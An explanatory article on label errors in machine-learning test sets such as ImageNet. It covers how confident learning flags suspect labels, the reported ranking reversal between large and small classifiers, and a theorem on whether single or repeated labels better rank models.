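# Label errors in machine-learning test sets and their effect on which models appear best

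## Test sets, labels and model rankings

In machine learning, programs called models learn a task from examples. A model can do well on the examples it trained on by memorising them, so its builders hold back some examples, called the test set, and use them only to score the finished model. Each test example has a label, which is the answer recorded for it, such as "whippet" for a photograph of a dog, "negative" for a film review or C for a multiple-choice question. In a programming or mathematics test, the answer key or a checking program serves as the label.

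A model's accuracy is the fraction of test examples for which its prediction matches the label. Researchers rank models by their accuracy on the same test set. This assumes that the labels are correct, but *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% are wrong across ten widely used test sets.

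A benchmark is a shared test set with a public ranking of models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, ranking models on the test part, and letting their builders compete. The essay treats the ranking, more than the score, as a benchmark's main product. A new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best result so far, a norm that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses as the "iron rule" of machine learning.

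The pressure to compare with top-ranked models depends on the field. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about public rankings of language models for *The Trust Paradox*. All three who worked on language processing said peer reviewers expect this comparison, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. The paper's main claim is that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough filter. Its own counts give this claim weaker support: three described filtering by leaderboard, five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. The sample was eight people recruited largely through one university department, so it can't show how common any of this is.

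Buyers use rankings too. Northcutt and colleagues say that practitioners traditionally choose which model to deploy by its test accuracy. In *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use benchmarks, the tally of purposes shows 18 for comparing models and 6 for finding the best model for a particular use. According to the MIT News article *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, companies shopping for a language model often narrow the field with ranking platforms and expect the top model to also perform best on their own sales reports or customer inquiries. Those platforms mostly rank models by users' votes and have no labels, but buyers draw the same inference from them as people draw from a test set.

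### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the best-documented example of how a dataset gets its labels. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only a model's first choice, is the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

The name ImageNet can refer to either a database or a test, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns. The database held about 14 million images in some 21,800 categories by 2014. The test, which is what researchers usually mean when they report a score, comes from a yearly competition that used 1,000 of those categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' account of the competition.

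The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The makers searched several image search engines for each category's names. For whippets, they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also searched in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each photograph's proposed label was the category they were searching for when they found it.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, then checked the images. Each worker saw a definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and picked out the images that contained the object. The makers wanted variety, so they told workers to accept images even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. Several people voted on each image, and an image stayed only if it won a convincing majority. The makers had at least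 ten people vote on a sample of images from each category to learn how much agreement that category needed. For example, an image of a Burmese cat might need five voters, while an image of a cat might need far fewer.

The resulting dataset had about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one of 1,000 labels. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers outside the competition use the validation images as their test set.

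The weak point was the question the workers answered. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. A worker asked whether a picture of a terrier shows a particular breed will probably say yes, whichever breed it is. If the search engine returned a terrier of the wrong breed, the vote was unlikely to catch the error.

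ImageNet's makers checked 1,500 of the competition's test images and found 5 errors, which is 99.7% correct. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 faulty labels among the 50,000 validation images, or 5.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from what each check counted as an error. A reviewer who asks only whether the labeled object is in the picture will accept many labels that they would reject if they also saw an alternative, and the 2021 study always showed one.

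Other test sets get their labels with even less human judgement. The IMDB set labels a film review negative if the reviewer scored the film four or less out of ten, and positive if the score was seven or more. The 20 Newsgroups set labels each message by the internet forum its writer posted it to. QuickDraw labels each doodle from an online game as what the player was supposed to draw, even if the player drew something else or gave up halfway. Students helped collect questions from free online sources for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers use to compare language models, and a copying error could change the answer key.

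### Four ways a label fails

Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect image to five workers, along with its recorded label and an alternative that a model had preferred. Workers could choose either label, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as faulty if fewer than three workers chose it, and used the votes to sort the 2,916 faulty ImageNet labels into four groups.

In the largest group, 1,428 images, a different label is correct. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) includes a digital watch that ImageNet labels "stopwatch" and a warplane labeled "projectile". Volkov and colleagues show a suspension bridge labeled "pier" and a snake labeled as a Saharan horned viper. They traced the snake photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah; the animal is a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly identical to non-experts. The equivalent error in an exam-style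 test set is a wrong answer key. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Ong and colleagues checked 5,700 of MMLU's questions and describe cases in which the source gives B as the answer but the test gives C.

Several labels can also be right at once, as they were for 597 of the images. One ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and four other things that have ImageNet categories. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, the spiked German army helmet. Its wearer is usually in military uniform, which is also a category and often takes up more of the picture. Some categories overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". In all these cases the recorded label is correct, but a model that gives another correct label is marked wrong. In one MMLU formal logic question, the correct answer is listed as (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C, and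 F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong although it is the same statement without the brackets.

For 293 images, workers judged that neither of the two labels they saw was right, though one of ImageNet's other 998 might still fit. In another case, ImageNet labels a photograph of a camel spider "tick", and workers accepted the model's suggestion of "scorpion", which is also wrong. Some test questions have no correct answer at all. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), which concerns models that turn questions into database queries, cites a test question about how many products a firm had discontinued. The database does not record whether a product is still on sale, so no query can be correct.

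On the remaining 598 images, no answer got a majority among the five workers. Expert sources can also disagree. One MMLU question concerns how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013. Gema and colleagues found that the website Our World in Data supports the recorded answer, while Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer conflicts with it.

Fewer than half of the faulty labels had an agreed replacement. Strictly, a label error is a recorded label that careful checking shows to be wrong for its example. The pickelhaube label is not an error in this sense. Published error counts differ partly because some include all four kinds, as the 3.3% estimate does, and others do not.

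### Original and corrected accuracy

Once people have checked and corrected a test set's labels, each model has two scores. Its original accuracy is the share of examples it gets right according to the published labels, and its corrected accuracy is the share it gets right according to the corrected ones. Nearly every leaderboard reports original accuracy. Corrected accuracy is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but someone has to pay to have the labels checked.

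Researchers compute corrected accuracy in different ways. Northcutt and colleagues replace a label when their reviewers agree on another and drop the example when they do not agree. Volkov and colleagues accept any object in the picture that has an ImageNet category and drop images that contain none. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the same group in Prague, counts every answer to an image with no valid label as correct. A model's corrected accuracy can therefore depend on the method used, even if the checkers agree about every picture.

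The effect of a label error on a model comparison depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Random errors, such as when a tired worker clicks the wrong box, can produce any label and so favour no model. Systematic errors follow a pattern, and models that share the pattern gain from it. In ImageNet, for example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player", and the makers' reliance on search engines and yes-or-no votes produced thousands of such patterns. Volkov and colleagues note that collecting more votes per image reduces random errors but does not correct a bias the voters share. Because the training images were labelled by the same process as the test images, a model can learn the bias as if it were part of the task. Tsipras and colleagues found that models often answer "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) where most people would name the uniform, presumably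 because ImageNet usually labels such images by the helmet.

How well a model can learn such quirks may depend on its capacity, meaning how complex a pattern it can fit. Capacity roughly corresponds to model size. Comparisons of capacity in this field often use the same few image classifiers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 share a design and have 18 and 50 layers. VGG-11 and VGG-19 share an older design and have 11 and 19 layers. NASNet is a high-capacity classifier whose layout came from an automated search. Within a family, the model with more layers has greater capacity, but comparisons between families are less exact.

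Multimodal language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, take images as well as text and reply in free text, so scoring one on ImageNet takes an extra step. A researcher can put all 1,000 category names in the prompt and ask for one, or let the model describe the picture and take the category name closest in meaning to the description. On the 31,250 images that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% with the original labels to 82.4% with the corrected ones. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed ahead, going from 90.1% to 90.0%. Part of GPT-4o's six-point gain comes from accepting several answers per image, not from correcting wrong labels.

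Label errors could still reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 60 of a test set's 1,000 items are mislabelled. A model that answers every item correctly matches only the other 940 labels and scores 94%. A second model gets 40 of the 940 correctly labelled items wrong, but gives the same wrong answer as the label on 45 of the 60 mislabelled ones. It matches 900 + 45 = 945 labels, scores 94.5% and ranks first. With corrected labels, the first model would score 100% and the second at most 91.5%. In general, a model outscores a perfect one whenever the number of wrong labels it matches exceeds the number of correctly labelled items it gets wrong. If it matched all 60 wrong labels, it could get 59 correctly labelled items wrong and still rank first.

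Now suppose the 60 errors are random, spread over 1,000 categories and over easy and hard items alike. A model will almost never match a random wrong label, so each model loses about 6% of the marks it deserves. A model with a corrected accuracy of 95% scores about 89.3%, and one with 90% scores about 84.6%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.7, but the better model still leads. With only two possible answers, a model earns an undeserved mark each time it errs on a mislabelled item, but the ranking is still the same, with scores of 89.6% and 85.2%.

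Real test sets contain both sorts of error, in proportions that nobody knows before checking, and the top models in a ranking are often less than 5 points apart. The scores are certainly wrong, but researchers disagree about whether the order of the models also changes.

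## The case that label errors can make the wrong model look best

In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues argued that label errors can change which model ranks first. They found errors in all ten of the highly cited test sets they examined. They then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose labels were wrong. Larger classifiers were more likely than smaller ones to repeat the wrong label and less likely to give the right one. ImageNet has too few such photographs for this to affect the overall ranking. In a test set with more errors, though, a buyer who relies on accuracy against the original labels could pick the larger model when the smaller one is right more often.

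The 34 classifiers were the pretrained models available in two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, around 2019. The finding therefore concerns image models of the late 2010s, and none of them were language models.

### Flagging suspects with confident learning

QuickDraw alone has 50 million drawings, so checking every label by hand was impractical. The researchers used a program to flag suspicious examples and paid people to check only those. The program uses confident learning, a method Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described in *Confident Learning*. The method requires the recorded labels and, for each example, a model's probability for every category, such as 70% dog and 30% fox. It works with any model that produces probabilities.

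The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that they come from a model that did not train on the example in question. A model that trained on a fox photograph labelled "dog" may have memorised the wrong label and would then predict it. Researchers usually avoid this with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, collect its predictions for the fourth, and repeat this until they have predictions for every part. In the 2021 study, the researchers got the best results by training a model on the training set first and then training it further on the test set with cross-validation. For ImageNet, they downloaded a pretrained ResNet-50 instead of doing the first stage themselves.

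Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, 60 labelled "dog" and 40 labelled "fox". The first step is to set a threshold for each category, equal to the model's average probability for that category over the photographs with that label. If the average is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox", a photograph counts as a likely dog if its dog probability is at least 0.8, and as a likely fox if its fox probability is at least 0.6. With more categories, a photograph can pass two thresholds, and it then goes to the category with the higher probability.

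Separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident about some categories than others. A photograph labelled "dog" with a fox probability of 0.7 passes the fox threshold, so it counts as a probable error. A photograph labelled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.65 passes neither threshold, so it isn't counted, although the model's best guess is "dog". A cruder method would count every disagreement between the label and the model's best guess as an error. *Confident Learning* includes a proof that this method fails when a model is overconfident about one category.

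Suppose the count comes out like this:

| Recorded label | Likely dog | Likely fox | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 45 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| fox | 4 | 28 | 8 | 40 |

The next step spreads the "neither" photographs over the other two columns in proportion. Of the 60 dog-labelled photographs, 50 passed a threshold, so their counts grow by 60/50, to 54 and 6. The fox row grows by 40/32, to 5 and 35. Dividing everything by 100 gives the estimated joint table of given and true labels:

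| Recorded label | Truly dog | Truly fox |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The diagonal entries are the shares of photographs whose recorded and true labels agree. They add up to 0.89, so the estimated error share is 0.11.

The joint table gives the number of errors but doesn't identify the mislabelled photographs. To find them, the 2021 study ranked examples by margin, which is the model's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label. The dog-labelled photograph with a fox probability of 0.7 has a margin of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The fox-labelled one with a dog probability of 0.65 has a margin of −0.3. A clear photograph of a dog, with a dog probability of 0.95, has a margin of +0.9. The program flags the 11 photographs with the lowest margins. This step doesn't use the thresholds, so it can flag a photograph that wasn't counted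 earlier.

MIT's lecture slides *Label Errors* (2024) work through the same count with eight pictures labeled cow, dog or fox. Five fall on the diagonal and two are suspected errors. The eighth is labeled "cow", but none of its probabilities reaches a threshold, and the slides mark it as probably not a cow, dog or fox.

The joint table also shows which categories people confuse. In ImageNet, *Confident Learning* estimates that 645 images of missiles are labeled "projectile", a broader category. It also finds two separate categories both named "maillot".

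The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true category. This fits errors between look-alike categories, such as tigers labelled "cheetah". But a half-hidden fox is presumably easier to mislabel than one in plain view. The MIT slides treat such errors as a separate kind and leave them out, because handling them takes too many further assumptions.

Under this assumption, *Confident Learning* proves that its method can find the errors exactly if, roughly, two conditions hold. Each label must be more common among examples that truly belong to it than among examples of any other category, and the model's probabilities, even if wrong, must fall on the right side of each threshold. Real models don't reliably meet the second condition, so the researchers paid people to check the flagged examples.

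### Five workers for each flagged example

Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each example independently. They saw the recorded label and the model's alternative in random order, next to clear examples of both categories. Pay was $7.20 an hour, assuming five seconds per image. Checking 15,620 examples cost $1,623, or about ten cents each.

As before, an example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted the recorded label. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the researchers checked a random sample of the flagged examples and scaled up the result. For the other eight sets, they checked every flagged example.

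| Test set | Contents | Examples | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs, 10 categories | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs, 100 categories | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 categories | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
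| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | forum messages | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips from YouTube | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

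The headline figure of 3.3% is the unweighted average of the last column, so MNIST's 10,000 digits count as much as QuickDraw's 50 million drawings. It is a minimum because it leaves out every error that the program failed to flag. An earlier workshop version by Northcutt and colleagues gave 3.4%, which still appears in press reports. The difference comes almost entirely from Caltech-256, where the earlier version checked only a sample.

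On average across the ten test sets, workers confirmed about half of the flagged examples. The rate ranged from 15% on MNIST to 90% on AudioSet, so a flag is much less reliable on some test sets than on others. Two of the false alarms were correctly labeled photographs that were odd examples of their categories. One shows part of an antique sewing machine, and the other, which ImageNet labels as a plane, shows a runway from the cockpit.

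The 3.3% also counts examples on which the workers failed to agree. In IMDB, these make up 552 of the 725 confirmed errors, and a majority chose the opposite label for the other 173. Counting only examples with an agreed replacement label gives an average of about 1.7% for the nine test sets where the researchers sorted the errors into kinds. This lower figure is the one that matters for comparing models, because a model can't be scored on an example that has no agreed answer.

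ImageNet has 1,428 examples of this kind among its 2,916 confirmed errors. They form what the researchers call the correctable set.

#### What the program missed

To find out how many errors the program had missed, the three authors and an experienced labeller reviewed a sample of ImageNet. They took one flagged and one unflagged photograph at random from each of the 1,000 categories. Nothing was flagged in 66 categories, so the sample had 1,934 photographs. At least two reviewers judged each photograph without knowing whether the program had flagged it, and looked up any animal or object they did not recognise. They spent 67 seconds per photograph, compared with the workers' five. They agreed at once on 77% of the photographs and discussed the rest until they reached a decision.

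They found label errors in 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged photographs make up 89% of ImageNet's validation set, so the program had missed errors in about 14% of the whole set. Adding these to the 6% already confirmed gives the study's estimate of about 20%. Later projects that relabelled ImageNet have produced different figures.

The 20% figure needs the same care as the 3.3% figure. Of the 160 unflagged photographs with a fault, most (91) showed both the recorded object and the model's alternative, so they had more than one correct label. In another 37, neither label was right. Only 32, or 3.2% of the sample, had a single better label.

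The review also casts some doubt on the crowd's corrections. On the same flagged photographs, the crowd preferred the model's alternative in 205 cases, while the experts preferred it in only 165. When neither label was right, workers tended to choose the model's suggestion, as when they accepted "scorpion" as the label for a camel spider. Some of the 1,428 "corrected" labels are therefore wrong too, and a model had proposed each of the wrong ones.

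### The ranking on all of ImageNet and on the correctable set

When the researchers scored the 34 classifiers on the whole corrected test set, they ranked in the same order as on the published labels.

The ranking did change when they scored the models on the correctable set alone. The table shows six of the 34 models, with each model's rank among the 34 in brackets. The second column gives accuracy on all 50,000 images with the published labels, from Northcutt's *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (2019). The other two come from the 2021 study's appendix and cover only the 1,428 correctable images.

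| Model | All images, original labels | Correctable set, original labels | Correctable set, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 80.8% (1) | 19.6% (1) | 66.3% (29) |
| Xception (Keras) | 77.2% (4) | 17.7% (2) | 68.3% (24) |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 75.1% (10) | 13.5% (20) | 73.7% (2) |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 70.4% (21) | 14.9% (9) | 66.8% (28) |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 68.4% (28) | 6.5% (34) | 82.4% (1) |
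| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 54.5% (34) | 11.1% (31) | 59.0% (34) |

The third column is the share of wrong labels that a model reproduced. NASNet gave the same wrong answer as the label on about 280 of the 1,428 images and ResNet-18 on about 93, and all of those answers counted as correct under the published labels. With corrected labels, NASNet fell from 1st to 29th and ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st. Both rankings cover only these 1,428 images. On ImageNet as a whole, ResNet-18 ranked 28th.

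The reversal was only partial. AlexNet, an old and weak model, ranked near the bottom under the original labels and last under the corrected ones. Two versions of SqueezeNet, also weak, were in the bottom three under both sets of labels. ResNet-18's result also differed greatly from those of related models. ResNet-34, the next size up, scored 72.6% on the corrected labels, slightly below the larger ResNet-50.

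This did not change the overall ranking because the correctable set is so small. ResNet-18 got about 1,177 of its images right and the PyTorch copy of ResNet-50 got about 1,053, so the smaller model led by about 124 images. On the other 47,000 or so images, which the study calls the benign set and treats as correctly labeled, ResNet-50 led by more than 3,000.

Readers have often missed this distinction. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets*, a news report on the paper, says that larger models did worse than smaller ones once the researchers had corrected ImageNet and CIFAR-10. That is true only of the correctable images. The paper's introduction makes the mistake easy to make, because a passage about noisy real-world data describes NASNet as "in fact worse" than ResNet-18 on corrected labels without repeating that this does not hold for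 ImageNet as a whole.

The reversal appeared whether the researchers required three, four or all five workers to agree on the corrected label, which gives 1,428, 960 and 468 images respectively. It did not appear in the same form when they gave credit for having the right label anywhere in a model's top five guesses. By that measure, models that did well on the original labels no longer tended to do badly on the corrected ones. The researchers suggest that training rewards a model mainly for its first guess, so that is where it picks up the labels' mistakes.

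They found the same pattern in 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 beat VGG-19. That evidence is weak because CIFAR-10's correctable set has only 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

Northcutt and colleagues offer two explanations. Smaller models may have too little capacity to learn the patterns in the label errors, which would help them on corrected labels. Alternatively, researchers have over the years kept the designs that scored best on ImageNet's published labels, so newer and larger models may have come to fit the labellers' habits. The study does not distinguish between these explanations or establish whether the models picked up the errors from the training labels, from repeated tuning on the validation set, or in some other way.

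### How many errors it takes for the smaller model to win

The researchers then asked how common label errors would have to be for the smaller model to outperform the larger one on a whole test set. They dropped the 1,488 ImageNet images on which reviewers found no single right label, which left 48,512. The 1,428 correctable images are 2.9% of those, a share called the noise prevalence.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* simulates a worse test set by removing correctly labeled images at random, without adding errors. This raises the share of images whose wrong labels can be corrected. Reaching a noise prevalence of 9% required removing about 69% of the correctly labeled images.

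A model's corrected accuracy at any noise prevalence N is then a weighted average of two numbers that do not change:

corrected accuracy = N × (accuracy on the correctable set) + (1 − N) × (accuracy on the sound examples)

Let D_B be the large model's lead on the sound examples and D_C the small model's lead on the correctable set. The small model gains N × D_C from the correctable examples and loses (1 − N) × D_B on the rest. It comes out ahead when

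N × D_C > (1 − N) × D_B, which is the same as N > D_B / (D_B + D_C).

If the large model leads by 2 points on sound examples and trails by 18 points on correctable ones, the two models score equally when correctable examples make up 2/(2 + 18), or 10%, of the total. The larger the lead on sound examples, the more errors it takes to cancel it.

The paper's best-known claim is that ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled examples "increases by just 6%". This means six percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%, so the share has to roughly triple. A relative increase of 6% would raise it only to 3.1%.

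The accuracies for the two PyTorch models put the crossing point at about 44%, not 9%. On the correctable set, ResNet-18 scored 82.42% and ResNet-50 scored 73.74%, so D_C is 8.68 points. The paper's appendix has no accuracies for the sound examples, but Northcutt's list of overall accuracies is a close substitute because about 94% of the images are sound. On that list, ResNet-50 scored 75.06% and ResNet-18 scored 68.37%, so D_B is about 6.69 points. The crossing point is therefore 6.69 / (6.69 + 8.68), or about 44%. For the two models to cross at 9%, ResNet-50 would need a lead of less than 0.9 points on the sound images, and its lead is more than seven times that.

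The 9% figure almost certainly comes from a different copy of ResNet-50. In the published version, Northcutt and colleagues plot both the Keras and the PyTorch copy, and they don't specify in the caption which one crosses ResNet-18 at 9%. The Keras copy fits, since it scored 70.35% overall, only 1.98 points above ResNet-18, and 66.81% on the correctable set, 15.61 points below it. The formula gives 1.98 / (1.98 + 15.61), or about 11%. Taking the correctable images out of the overall accuracy lowers this to about 10%. The remaining gap could easily come from the 1,488 images without a clear label, which are counted in Northcutt's list but not in the simulation. The same plot also marks a crossing at 43%, about where the formula puts the PyTorch pair.

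The headline example compares ResNet-18 with a weak Keras copy of ResNet-50. That copy is almost five points less accurate than the PyTorch one on ImageNet as a whole, and seven points less accurate on the correctable set. Northcutt had already noticed in 2019 that ResNet models did better in PyTorch, and that Keras's advertised accuracies were usually higher than the ones he could reproduce. The PyTorch copies of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 would switch places in the ranking only if more than four in ten test labels were wrong and correctable. None of the ten test sets comes close to that share. NASNet and ResNet-18 also switch places at about 44%.

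The general argument still holds, since any small model that leads on the correctable set will win at some noise prevalence. But while the paper states that "small increases" in mislabelled test data can destabilise benchmarks, the increase has to be very large for most of the pairs of models it compares.

They add that their figures probably understate the problem, because the program missed some correctable images. Their expert review allows a rough check. If 18% of flagged and 3% of unflagged photographs have a single better label, the true noise prevalence in ImageNet is about 5.5%, which is nearly twice the 2.9% they started from but still short of 9%. This comparison assumes that the models would perform the same on the missed images as on those a ResNet-50 had flagged, which nobody tested.

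The simulation's larger assumption is that noisier datasets have the same kinds of errors as ImageNet. Removing correctly labeled images from ImageNet raises the share of errors in the test set but doesn't change their kind. The authors expect the result to represent real datasets with more errors. It may, if those errors also come from confusable categories and from shortcuts in collecting the data. But if a company's labels are worse because hurried staff clicked the wrong box on easy pictures, the larger model will presumably get most of those pictures right and keep its lead. The authors' evidence for their assumption is that most of the errors they found in their ten test sets were systematic.

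On original accuracy, which is measured against the published labels, the larger models stayed ahead at nearly every noise prevalence. Among the seven models the researchers plotted, only one pair changed places, at a prevalence of 13%. A buyer with a very noisy test set would therefore see the familiar ranking and have no reason to suspect it was wrong.

### What the authors advise

Because accuracy on the original labels doesn't reveal when label errors have made the wrong model look best, Northcutt and colleagues recommend correcting at least the test labels and then choosing models by corrected accuracy. Correcting the labels also shows whether the dataset is noisy enough for the problem to arise. They recommend using confident learning to decide which labels to check first, since the ImageNet photographs it flagged were 2.6 times as likely to have a faulty label as those it didn't flag.

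If money is short, they would spend it on the test labels and accept worse training labels. They also suggest that people whose data is noisier than the standard test sets might do better with smaller models. This second recommendation is their weakest, because in most of their comparisons the smaller model would need many label errors to come out ahead, and something other than its size could explain why ResNet-18 did so well.

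They also suggest that benchmark organisers keep a secret set of examples whose published labels are wrong and whose correct labels only the organisers know. A model that matches the wrong labels much more often than its rivals do has probably learned the test set's mistakes. They leave open how best to divide a fixed budget for checking labels between the training and test sets.

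## The case that rankings survive label errors

In an essay introducing his 2025 book, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, computer scientist Moritz Hardt draws on the ImageNet years to argue that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models usually does. If the order is what matters, wrong labels do harm only when they change it, so a test set could contain thousands of them and still be a good benchmark.

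Hardt's research group makes the strongest version of this claim in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writing that noisy labels are "not a problem for reliable benchmarking". The group supports this with a theorem about test sets with imperfect labels and an experiment that ranked well-known models on a deliberately messy dataset. Both are good evidence, but they hold under conditions that the statement leaves out.

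### How random errors shrink a lead

The theorem comes from *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024; revised April 2026). It concerns two models that answer yes-or-no questions, one of which is truly more accurate by a margin ε. A benchmark builder tries to find out which model is better by scoring both on examples labelled by hired annotators. Each annotator gives the right label with probability q, which is above one half.

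For each example, Dorner and Hardt define a gap indicator G, which is +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse model does, and 0 if the two models give the same answer. The average of G over the test set is the better model's lead in original accuracy. Examples on which the models agree don't affect this lead, because a wrong label there helps or hurts both equally.

Where the models disagree, one of them must be right, since there are only two possible answers. A correct label gives the mark to the model that deserves it, and a wrong label gives it to the other. So out of every 100 marks that a model deserves, it wins 100q and its rival wins 100(1 − q). The net advantage is 2q − 1 times what it should be. This applies to both models' marks, so the expected value of G is

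(2q − 1) × ε.

If 95% of the labels are right, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.5. It shrinks to 3 if 80% are right, and to 1 if 60% are right. The lead disappears when only half the labels are right, but it stays positive as long as more than half are. The same rule cut a 5-point lead to 4.4 in the earlier example of a two-answer test with 6% random errors.

However, a smaller lead is easier to lose by chance. On a limited number of examples, the worse model might win because the examples or labels happened to favor it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average strays far from its expected value, implies that the worse model ties or wins with probability at most e^(−n × g² / 2), where n is the number of examples and g is the expected value of G. Labels that are 80% right multiply g by 0.6, so the test needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many examples to give the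 same guarantee as with perfect labels.

### One label each on more examples

A test-set builder with a fixed budget can either pay several annotators to vote on each example or label more examples once each. Voting is the usual choice, and ImageNet's makers used it. Dorner and Hardt prove that single labels are better for determining which of two models is more accurate.

If each label is right with probability q, the majority of three votes is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so labels that are 80% right become 89.6% right. The factor 2q − 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.792, which makes the expected lead 1.32 times as large. In general, three votes multiply the lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. The same money would pay for three times as many examples with one label each. Hoeffding's limit depends on n × g², so tripling n has the same effect as multiplying the lead by the square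 root of 3, or about 1.73. The extra examples therefore always help more than the extra votes. Dorner and Hardt show that the same is true of any larger number of votes.

This argument compares two upper limits on the chance of a mistake, and one could be looser than the other. The proof itself uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the actual rate at which that chance falls as the test set grows. If G is +1, −1 and 0 with probabilities x, y and z, the chance of a mistake on n test examples is at most (2√(xy) + z)^n and falls at the same exponential rate.

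Suppose one model is right 85% of the time, another 75%, and the labels 75%, all independently. The better model alone matches the label with probability x = 0.1875, the worse model alone with probability y = 0.1375, and both or neither with probability z = 0.675. With n labelled examples, the chance of failing to identify the better model is at most (z + 2√(xy))ⁿ, which here is 0.9961ⁿ. For 1,500 examples labelled once, that limit is 0.3%. If the test set's builder instead takes the majority of three votes on each of 500 examples, the limit rises to 2.5%. The difference matters more when many models compete. Dorner and Hardt calculate that 1,500 single labels are enough to pick the best of more than 17 models with 95% confidence. By the same formula, three votes on each of 500 examples are enough for only about three models.

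At q = 0.5, both designs are equally useless. The proof shows that single labels become the better design as q rises above 0.5. Cramér's theorem covers only sufficiently large budgets, so Dorner and Hardt checked smaller ones by computer. They calculated exact probabilities for almost five billion settings, with 1 to 1,001 examples, 3 or 11 votes, and accuracies from 50% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. Whenever the theorem's assumptions held, single labels did at least as well, apart from differences of around one part in a trillion, which they attributed to rounding. They conjecture that the result holds for test sets of any size.

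#### Limits of the theorem

The proof covers only questions with two possible answers. With more answers, the most popular label among several voters might carry enough information to make voting competitive, and Dorner and Hardt leave this open. They also don't cover ways of voting that use fewer labels, such as asking two people and adding a third only if they disagree.

The theorem concerns the order of models, so someone who needs to know a model's actual accuracy still needs accurate labels. A model that is right 90% of the time scores only 74% against labels that are 80% right, if the errors are independent. A hospital checking whether a screening model meets a minimum standard would learn little from that score.

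The case for labelling new examples rather than collecting extra votes also depends on unlabelled examples being cheap, which is true of photographs on the web but not of biopsies. By the Hoeffding comparison, if labels are 80% right, three votes per example are better value than one when obtaining an example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. The theorem is not an argument against repairing an existing test set, as Northcutt and colleagues did with five workers per flagged image, because the examples there are fixed and extra votes can help.

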